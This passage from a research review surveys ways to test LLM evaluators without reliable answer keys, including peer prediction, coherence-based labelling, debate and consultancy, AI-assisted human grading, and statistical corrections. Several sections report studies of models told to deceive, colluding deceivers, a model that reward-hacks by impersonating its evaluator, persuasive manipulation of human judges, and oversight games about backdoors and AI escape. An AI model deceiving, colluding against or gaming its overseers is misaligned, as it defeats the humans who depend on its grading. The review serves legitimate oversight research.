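A second theorem drops the assumption of identical beliefs. If beliefs come from the same population and differ by a limited amount, honest reporting is approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts. The theorem's statement implies that halving the possible gain from dishonesty requires roughly twice as many participants and experts, but a step in the proof implies roughly four times as many, so the exact requirement is unclear. Most of the experiments used a single expert, so this theorem has little bearing on them.

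### Training and testing with weak experts

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, drawn from existing tests such as MATH and MMLU. Participants wrote free-form answers with their reasoning, and the researchers used the answer keys only to check the results.

In the training experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used peer prediction to score answers from four copies of the model, one of which was told to deceive, and trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The expert was SmolLM-135M, about one-sixtieth the size of the participants. This training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on direct grades from 1 to 10, even when a 7B model did the grading.

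To test resistance to deception, the researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. They measured how well the scores separated the two groups. Participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and experts ranged from 135 million to 7 billion. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times larger than the evaluator. Peer prediction generally became more resistant to deception as the size gap widened, and still worked when participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

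Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a strong expert can predict much of the target's answer unaided, while a weak one has to rely on the source. An honest source therefore improves a weak expert's predictions more, and a deceptive source harms them more.

The trend isn't steady, though. The table shows how often an honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B outscored a deceptive copy, with different experts.

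| Expert | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% |

With the 3B expert, the deceptive copy won more than half the time, while an expert as large as the participants did fairly well. Qwen2.5-3B was also a poor expert for several other participants, so the choice of expert seems to matter as well as its size. Qiu and colleagues advise trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers.

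Catching deliberate deception is also different from recognising correct answers. In another test, the researchers correlated scores with whether each answer was right, using four participants with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or evaluator | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
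| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7B expert, peer prediction tended to give correct answers lower scores than wrong ones. Direct grading by a 7B evaluator beat peer prediction with any expert. Peer prediction therefore looks most useful when the only evaluators a developer can trust are much weaker than the models they have to grade.

The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suggest that beliefs differ less in science and mathematics, which would bring those subjects closer to the first theorem's assumptions.

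### Coordinated lies and dishonest experts

The theorems cover only one participant deviating alone, so they don't rule out several participants gaining by lying together. Qiu and colleagues tested four Llama 3.1 8B participants, varying how many were instructed to deceive. With a 7B expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but deceivers scored better when there were two or more. With a 360M expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants deceived, and the results were mixed when three did.

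Peer prediction therefore doesn't always reward the majority. In another test with honest and deceptive versions of three models, where neither side had a majority, weaker experts again did better. But the deceivers in these experiments were instructed separately and didn't plan their answers together. Models that agreed on a false answer in advance would predict each other much better.

Another risk is that a dishonest expert could favour a source by understating the probability it gave the target's answer before seeing the source's answer. If it reports 0.25 instead of 0.5, the source's score rises by 0.69. The method also scores the expert, using $\ln P(A_t \mid A_s) + \ln P(A_t)$, and the lie lowers that score by the same 0.69. This discourages lying only if the expert is trained on its score, which Qiu and colleagues didn't do. They relied on evidence that weak models tend not to deceive.

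### Scoring judgments by mutual information

Qiu and colleagues scored answers to questions, but a developer choosing an evaluator needs to score judgments of other work. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) came closer to this by scoring peer reviews. It used the same difference in log probabilities, so a review scored higher if it helped a language model predict another review of the same work. GPT-4o first rewrote the reviews in a standard style so that similar phrasing wouldn't raise the score. In one version, the predicting model also saw the abstract, so a review got credit only for what it added to the abstract.

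On reviews of 30 student project proposals, this version's scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with an instructor's grades. Direct grading by GPT-4o did slightly better, at 0.54, but was easier to fool. When the researchers replaced human reviews of conference papers with reviews that a model had made up from the abstract alone, GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while the mutual-information scores fell by 0.57.

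Peer prediction can still reward reviews that repeat obvious points. Several large models outscored human reviewers, possibly because they restated strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had already listed. When the predicting model also saw a summary of those points, the human reviewers scored highest. Xu and colleagues also warn that if GPT-4o wrote every review, the method might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score.

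Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replaced the probabilities with a simple question. An evaluator sees two responses and decides whether they are about the same source text. Some pairs really are, and the researchers made the others by shuffling. The score is

$$\text{share of real pairs accepted} + \text{share of shuffled pairs rejected} - 1$$

The experiments compared faithful summaries, translations and reviews with manipulated or lazy ones, using GPT-4o-mini for both methods. When GPT-4o-mini graded reviews directly without reference material, it scored the bad ones higher by 1.69 standard deviations. With the same-source question, the good ones scored higher by 1.82. But on individual pairs of reviews, the same-source question was barely better than chance at distinguishing two faithful reviews from one faithful and one bad. Direct grading also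 improved greatly with reference material, and on medical summaries it separated good work from bad more clearly than the same-source question did.

This approach also tests the evaluator, because the developer knows which pairs came from shuffling. But an evaluator that is good at recognising shared content may still be bad at judging quality. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that a model could raise its score by adding as much detail from the source as possible, useful or not, but they didn't test this.

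### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) looks for mutual predictability among one model's own labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text, and search for a set of labels $D$ that maximises

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled items}) - I(D)$$

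Here $y_i$ is the label on item $x_i$, $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same mathematics problem both being labeled correct. Without the second term, the search could label everything "true", because identical labels are perfectly predictable. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time, usually keeping only changes that raise $U$.

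Developers can train an evaluator on these labels. Llama models trained this way judged mathematics solutions correctly 77.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. ICM identified which of two blog posts a man had written with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. This suggests that the method can draw out skills that human graders lack.

ICM can't find a standard that the model has no reason to consider. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. Similarly, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that such methods succeed when the pretrained model's expectations closely match the process that generated the data.

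Later work makes the original results look less impressive. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that showing the model examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing the model what the task is. When they ran ICM on one dataset, its labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46%. They also found that the contradiction rule for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, used the correct labels, so if a model recognised one false answer to a question, the rule could reveal that others were false too.

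Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods on harder data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In place of ICM itself, they included a method that needs less compute and reuses a model's predictions as examples in the next round. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods, including this substitute, produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Labels based on political leaning can predict each other very well, so a developer without correct labels might never notice the mistake.

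### When evaluators share a misconception

Shared misconceptions cause the same problem for peer prediction. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. One model's wrong answer would therefore be a good predictor of another's.

The three hypothetical evaluators from the discussion of agreement rates show how much this can matter. Evaluators 2 and 3 are wrong on the same items 6% of the time when their errors are independent, and 15% of the time when they share errors. The table gives each evaluator's average score as a source, assuming that the expert knows how often each pair agrees and that "yes" and "no" items are equally common and equally hard.

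| Evaluator | Accuracy | Score with independent errors | Score when 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.075 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.041 | 0.122 |

With independent errors, the scores rank the evaluators correctly. With shared errors, the most accurate evaluator comes last, even though all three report honestly.

The theorems explain why a model trained on the score has an incentive to report what it believes. They don't help a developer choose between finished evaluators, because that depends on which one's beliefs are more accurate.

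Asking evaluators for written reasons might help, since the expert can learn little from a yes/no verdict. Two evaluators can easily both reject a proof by chance, but they are unlikely to blame the same line unless it is wrong or something about it misled them both. However, scoring reasons would also reward evaluators for mentioning whatever the others are likely to mention, including points that don't affect the verdict.

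## Human graders with AI assistance

People who can't grade a piece of work on their own can often check a specific claim about it. For example, someone with no medical training can't tell whether a list of warning signs is complete, but if told that a particular sign is missing, they can look for it in a medical guideline. If AI assistance can break hard judgments into checks like this, developers can go back to testing evaluators against human graders.

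### Critique, consultancy and debate

An assistant told a nurse-midwife to withhold magnesium sulfate if the patient was breathing slowly or had lost her knee reflexes. Suppose an LLM evaluator decides that this reply names every warning sign. The verdict is wrong because the guideline also lists low urine output. A grader with no medical training has to decide whether to accept the verdict.

In critique, a model lists possible flaws, in this case that the reply leaves out urine output. The grader finds urine output in the guideline, sees that the reply doesn't mention it, and overrules the evaluator. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The models sometimes made flaws up, so graders still had to check each one.

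In consultancy, one model argues for one verdict and the grader questions it before deciding. Suppose the model defends the evaluator, and the grader asks whether there are any other warning signs. The model answers that breathing and reflexes are the ones that show an overdose directly. That sounds reasonable, and urine output never comes up. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment with human consultants, many verdicts were wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. In a variant called open consultancy, it argues for the answer it picks as correct, which is closer to how people normally use AI.

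In debate, two models argue for opposite verdicts:

1. Each model writes an opening argument. One says that the reply covers the signs of an overdose, and the other quotes the guideline on urine output.
2. Each reads the other's argument and responds, often for three rounds in total. The first model now has to explain why a sign on the list doesn't count.
3. The grader reads the exchange and picks a verdict.

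Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, because the opponent only has to expose one weak point in a false account. If they are right, the grader could concentrate on the point in dispute, and models trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth.

This could fail if the grader doesn't understand the refutation or prefers the side that sounds more confident. A false argument can also be so complicated that the honest model can't show where it goes wrong. Advanced models might also work together to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*).

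### Weaker models judging stronger ones

Most experiments ask graders to choose between two answers to a question rather than to check an evaluator's verdict, but both require deciding which of two claims is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models in place of human graders. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and four models, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, chose the answers. The nine tasks included reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images.

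Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Such a consultant is easy to beat, since anyone who always believed it would be right only 50% of the time. Letting the weaker model answer alone is a harder baseline to beat. On reading tasks where only the debaters saw the text, debate beat this baseline for every model except Gemma 7B, though giving the models the text worked better still. On text-only tasks where everyone had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and hurt Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

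The reading results fit with *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which mainly studied one reading task with a text hidden from the judge. It found that debate helped both people and models, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. On the wider set of tasks, stronger debaters improved accuracy only slightly. Much of the benefit in the earlier study probably came from debaters quoting evidence from the hidden text.

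Debate looks more useful when the models choose their own side. In open consultancy, the weaker models were about equally likely to be convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made them much better at noticing wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. If the stronger model is right on a share $c$ of questions, and the judge is correct with probability $r$ when it is right and $w$ when it is wrong, overall accuracy is

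$$A = cr + (1-c)w$$

Suppose $r = 0.95$ and $w = 0.20$ under open consultancy, and $r = 0.85$ and $w = 0.50$ under debate. With $c = 0.75$, both give 76% accuracy. With $c = 0.95$, consultancy gives 91% and debate 83%, even though debate catches far more of the errors. Overall accuracy can therefore obscure an advantage in catching errors, which is the benefit that matters most when testing a strong evaluator, whose mistakes are rare.

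Elasky and colleagues compared open consultancy with a version of debate in which a critic could agree or disagree with a proposed answer. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on coding and logic problems. The critic raised the weaker model's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs, mostly because the weaker model stopped accepting wrong answers. It made no difference for the other two pairs.

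The critic helped when it was better than the weaker model at telling right answers from wrong ones and the weaker model checked the critic's claims. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The study had only five pairs, and in each the two conditions either both held or both failed, so it can't separate their effects. A developer can at least test for both conditions on items with known answers before relying on a critic.

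The critic's first message provided all of the benefit. Further rounds changed few verdicts, which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found when they cut debates from three rounds to one. A single critique is therefore a low-effort way to start.

Rewarding models for winning tests the method more severely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model earned rewards for mathematics solutions that a weaker evaluator judged correct. Without an opponent, the model learned to insert text impersonating the evaluator, and 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained it to criticise solutions, the evaluator's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without an opponent.

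This worked only with a limit on critique length. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. The researchers think training models to debate will teach them to exploit the evaluator unless something restrains them.

### How supervision changes with the capability gap

Engels and colleagues measured how well weaker models supervise stronger ones as the gap between them grows. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A supervisor with rating $E_G$ succeeds against a model with rating $E_H$ with probability

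$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so one rated 400 points lower succeeds about 9% of the time. Each model had separate ratings as a supervisor and as an opponent in four games. The researchers compared these with its general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' replies. In their theory, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps.

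More capable models judged debates better on three of four datasets, but more capable debaters did not win more often. This suggests that improving the judge helps even against strong debaters.

The researchers also estimated how often supervision would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability. They allowed for several steps, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

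| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding the hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor planted in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest figure but barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. The estimates also come from simple games played by models from early 2025 and earlier.

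### People judging debates between frontier models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) is the best recent test with people. In its experiments, 507 people read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but didn't change significantly after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

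The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so guessing again at random would also have raised its score, to about 50%. With about a hundred people per condition, the standard error of the final score is around five points, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them.

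Developers may be able to get more accurate verdicts from the same graders by taking their confidence into account. Participants who had read debates were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on confident ones, gave an accuracy of 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards didn't help.

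Debate had mixed effects on models in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but cut the small Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. The models could probably recall many of the facts without debate, so it gave them less new information.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can sway people even when an opponent can respond. They had 369 people read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a persuasive trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Across all the tricks, verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. Participants who correctly identified the side using the trick chose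 it less often than others did (48% against 63%), but only 30% identified it.

The researchers had kept only tricks that changed at least one model's verdict, so average persuasive writing might have less effect. They also found that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order may not have caused this difference. There were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke second may have been harder.

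### When people expect the model to be right

In both of those studies, people could learn nothing about which side was right from the model's choice of side. But someone checking a strong evaluator usually knows its verdict and that it tends to be correct. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct.

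In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with an AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. A reanalysis found that, on the exam questions, conversations that led to correct answers were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the participant compared with 5.6 for wrong answers. Accuracy was highest when participants didn't talk to the assistant at all. The pattern also appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model, but not on the questions about long stories.

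Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the assistant's answer. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, for a score of 47.5%. If the model is right on 70% of questions, including 70% of those the person doesn't know, then together they score

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 79\%$$

This strategy beats both the person and the model, although nobody has checked any of the model's output. It stops working once the model's remaining mistakes are on questions that the person can't answer. The conversation lengths don't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. But the arithmetic shows that beating both the person and the model doesn't prove that people can supervise a stronger model.

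The researchers then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could chat with it were right 69% of the time. When people were also shown a short argument for each answer, their accuracy rose to 73%, still no better than the model alone.

The main experiment gave people much more time. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, the participants:

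1. said how likely each of the two answers was to be right;
2. read GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always;
3. updated their probabilities;
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI;
5. gave their final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored 75% by accepting every answer. After doing their research, those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%.

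Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. That can be a good reason, but only if the research would probably have exposed a mistake. If a model is right 75% of the time and research exposes a wrong answer with probability $f$, the chance that an answer is right when research finds no problem is

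$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25(1-f)}$$

This is 94% if $f = 0.8$ but only 79% if $f = 0.2$. Even then, average confidence in the wrong answers should fall, because some searches would expose them. The participants' average confidence in them rose, which suggests they gave too much weight to finding nothing.

Experts also judged that, for the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods on two-option questions, and they caution that the results may not carry over to stronger methods, such as debates over several rounds. They knew of no published test in which people using any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. The study by Carro and colleagues isn't such a test, because its consultant had to argue for both answers in turn.

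### Combining human and AI verdicts

A developer can accept the evaluator's verdict when the evaluator is confident and send only the remaining items to people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls combining labels in this way hybridisation. It also warns that people may always defer to an assistant that gives them an answer with a persuasive explanation, in which case there is little point in asking them.

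*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested AI-assisted human graders on judging whether statements were factually accurate, a task at which the AI outperformed people. AI assistance made people more accurate, but not as accurate as the AI alone. Giving AI-assisted people only the items on which the AI was unsure, and leaving the rest to the AI, was more accurate than using either for every item.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose an evaluator is confident about 80% of items.

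| Who gives the verdict | Confident items | Other items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| People | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| Evaluator on confident items, people on the rest | 95% | 70% | 90% |

People are worse overall but better on the items that are hard for the evaluator. If a new version of the evaluator scored 75% on those items, it would reach 91% overall on its own, and involving people would lower accuracy. The developer therefore has to recheck the cut-off with each new model. The method also needs an evaluator whose confidence tracks its accuracy, because people never review its confident mistakes.

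Sending each item to whichever grader is more confident also works only if people tend to be more confident when they are right. They were in the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, but in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people grew more confident in wrong answers as they did research. Recording people's confidence before they see the evaluator's verdict would avoid some of this misplaced confidence.

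Having people and AI decide together is less promising than dividing the items between them. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

### The risk of persuasion

Any assistant that can explain a verdict can also argue for a wrong one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including laypeople and experts with strong incentives to persuade, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI out-persuaded the experts. The experiments measured how far AI could persuade people, not whether it could make them accept a false verdict while an equally skilled opponent argued back. The results are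 most worrying for consultancy, where there is no opponent.

Persuasion can do more damage than ordinary mistakes when a developer is choosing between two evaluators. Suppose the better evaluator is right on a share $q$ of the items on which they disagree, and an assisted grader is right with probability $h$ whichever evaluator is correct. The grader will side with the better evaluator on a share

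$$q' = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2q-1)(2h-1)$$

With $q = 0.7$ and $h = 0.8$, this is 62%, and about 65 disputed items would make the lead twice its standard error. If $h$ is only 0.576, as in the debates with Claude Opus 4.5, this falls to 53%. The developer would then need about 1,100 items, which is expensive but possible.

More items won't help if the worse evaluator's side is consistently more persuasive. A shift of 8.6 points, as Liu and colleagues found, would lower the better evaluator's 53% to about 44%, and the developer would choose the worse evaluator. To reduce this risk, the developer can hide the evaluators' own explanations, have a single model argue for both verdicts at equal length, and vary the order between graders.

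## Auditing an evaluator with a small set of trusted labels

A developer who can't check every verdict may still be able to establish a few hundred trusted labels through an expert panel, a long investigation or a formal proof. Ordinary human grades contain too many errors to serve as trusted labels. The developer can use the trusted labels to measure how an evaluator errs and adjust its results on thousands of other items, without assuming that different evaluators err independently.

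### Correcting a pass rate

The correction needs two figures from the labelled items. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the evaluator passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a share $\theta$ of all answers are good, the evaluator's pass rate is

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

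$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If an evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 70% of answers, the corrected rate is 0.5/0.7, or about 71%.

The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The same evaluator would pass 48% of a model's answers if 40% were good, and 83% if 90% were good. It overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, so a 50-point gap between two models is measured as 35 points.

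In their study of AI reviewers, Kim and colleagues used the formula to correct GPT-5.4's count of how often two reviewers made similar criticisms. GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 labelled pairs, and they applied these figures to 65,704 pairs. Estimates like this can depend on very few labels when the thing counted is rare. If GPT-5.4 had called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected figure would have been 2.1%, but one more false alarm among the 94 labelled pairs that weren't similar would have lowered it to 0.9%.

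Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a margin of error that accounts for this. With $n$ unlabelled items, $m_1$ labelled good answers and $m_0$ labelled bad ones, and writing $q_1$ for sensitivity and $q_0$ for specificity, the squared standard error is approximately

$$\frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

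In the 71% example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points with 200 randomly chosen labels and unlimited unlabelled items. The share of good answers among those 200 labels alone has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the correction would not have made the estimate more precise. The correction can, however, use labels from an older batch with a different share of good answers, as long as the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

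### Prediction-powered inference

When the labelled items are a random sample of the items to grade, prediction-powered inference uses them more efficiently. The developer averages the evaluator's verdicts on $N$ unlabelled items, then adds its average error on $n$ labelled ones:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y^*(x_j) - J(x_j)\big)$$

Suppose an evaluator passes 70% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers it passes 69%, while 72% pass according to the trusted labels. The evaluator's pass rate is 3 points too low on the labelled answers, so the estimated true pass rate for the unlabelled answers is 73%.

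A noisy evaluator can make this estimate worse than the labelled average alone. The remedy is to add only a fraction of the difference between the evaluator's two pass rates to the labelled average, 72%. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) gives the best fraction, which is about 0.68 for an evaluator like the one above and brings the estimate to 72.7%.

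With this weighting and unlimited unlabelled items, $n$ labels are worth as much as

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

labels without the evaluator, where $r$ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the trusted labels.

| Correlation $r$ | What 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

Adding an evaluator's judgments only modestly reduces the number of trusted labels needed, unless the correlation $r$ between the two is very high. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences in 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. If both options won equally often and errors were balanced, $r$ would be about 0.37, and 200 trusted labels combined with GPT-5.2's judgments would give only about the same precision as 231 trusted labels alone.

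### Labels from one model's answers may not fit another's

An evaluator can be good at grading one model and bad at grading another, so reusing one model's labels for another is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to grade Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

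| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Pass-rate correction, one set of labels for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Pass-rate correction, separate labels | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, sharing labels made a wrong answer much worse, and its 95% interval of −49 to −19 made it look conclusive. This happened because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the models. Separate labels widened the interval so much that the pass-rate correction was useless. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the lead threefold.

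Fiedler recommends reporting this denominator for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting any correction. A very low value is a good reason to reject an evaluator, but a reasonable one doesn't make it safe to share labels. In mathematics the denominators were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied.

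### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that an evaluator can't greatly reduce the number of trusted labels needed when it is no better than the model it grades. Suppose it grades at least half of the model's answers correctly but is no more accurate at grading than the model is at answering. Then $r^2$ is at most 0.5, so the evaluator can at most halve the number of labels needed.

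For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the evaluator makes 10 grading mistakes. In a favourable case, the evaluator rejects all 10 wrong answers and also 10 right ones. Half of its rejections are mistaken, and each trusted label is worth 1.8 labels used alone. If it instead misses 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones, each label is worth only about 1.25. The evaluator is 90% accurate in both cases, but it makes as many mistakes as the model does, and these obscure the failures the developer wants to count.

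The proof covers pass/fail scores, labels on randomly chosen items, and methods that are right on average but don't model why the evaluator errs on particular items. A similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference when the evaluator reports probabilities instead of verdicts. If the evaluator makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises from two to four.

An evaluator can exceed the limit, even when it grades a stronger model, if grading is easier than answering. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found that each trusted label was usually worth less than two, and often much less. With pass/fail verdicts, the exception was when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a label was never worth as much as two with GPT-4 as the evaluator, even when it graded weaker chatbots. These models are old, but the comparison that matters, even for newer models,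 is between the evaluator and the model it grades.

The result does not depend on the skill of human graders. Suppose ordinary graders are right on 70% of items, an evaluator is right on 85%, and the newest model answers 90% of questions correctly. The evaluator is much more accurate than the graders it replaces, but it can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed to score the new model. The graders can't supply those labels, because they are wrong more often than the evaluator. On a harder test, where the model scores 40%, the limit no longer applies to this evaluator. Even then, if the evaluator were equally accurate on right and wrong answers, it would reduce the number of trusted labels needed by a factor of only about 1.9.

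The limit applies to estimating a model's score. A developer who only wants to know which of two evaluators is better can avoid far more labeling by choosing which items to label.

### The UK AI Security Institute's framework

Pass-rate corrections treat all of an evaluator's errors alike, but a developer may want to know whether it is harsh in general, harsh on one model, or swayed by length. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, estimate these effects together. They model each score as the result of an underlying value

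$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{grader, model}}$$

where the terms stand for the overall average, the grader's leniency, the quality of the model that wrote the answer, and any extra leniency the grader shows that model. Cut-offs $c_k$, which the method also estimates, turn $\phi$ into a score from 1 to 10:

$$\Pr[\text{score} \le k] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_k - \phi)}}$$

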